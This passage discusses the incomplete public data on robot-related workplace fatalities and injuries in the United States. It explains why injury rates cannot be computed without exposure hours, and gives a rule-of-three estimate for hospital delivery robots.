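Even the counts of robot-related deaths and injuries are incomplete. In *Robot-related fatalities at work in the United States, 1992–2017* (2023), Layne identified 41 deaths in 26 years. About 83 per cent involved stationary robots, and in most cases the robot struck the worker, often during maintenance. Sanders, Şener and Chen (2024) searched severe-injury reports to the federal workplace-safety agency and found 77 robot accidents between 2015 and 2022, which caused 93 injuries. Stationary robots mainly caused finger amputations and fractures of the head and torso, while mobile robots mainly caused leg and foot fractures.

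Those reports cover only hospital admissions, amputations and lost eyes, and leave out states that run their own workplace-safety programmes. Most of the machines were probably conventional industrial robots repeating programmed motions, so the figures do not show how a robot controlled by a VLA would behave. They do suggest where to look for hazards, including during repairs. A safety filter that staff switch off for repairs would not have helped in many of the fatal cases.

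Neither study can give a rate, because nobody recorded how many hours people spent near the robots. The number of robots installed can't replace that figure, because an arm behind a locked fence may run all year without anyone in reach, while the hospital delivery robot passes patients all day.

The public evidence on pavement delivery robots and humanoids consists mostly of individual incidents and videos. The federal crash order covers only road vehicles, and the makers of these robots do not generally publish operating hours. Even a short record would be useful. Ten hospital robots working 12 hours a day would accumulate 43,800 hours in a year. If they injured nobody, then by the rule of three we could be 95 per cent confident that the true rate was below about one injury per 14,600 hours, or three a year in that hospital.
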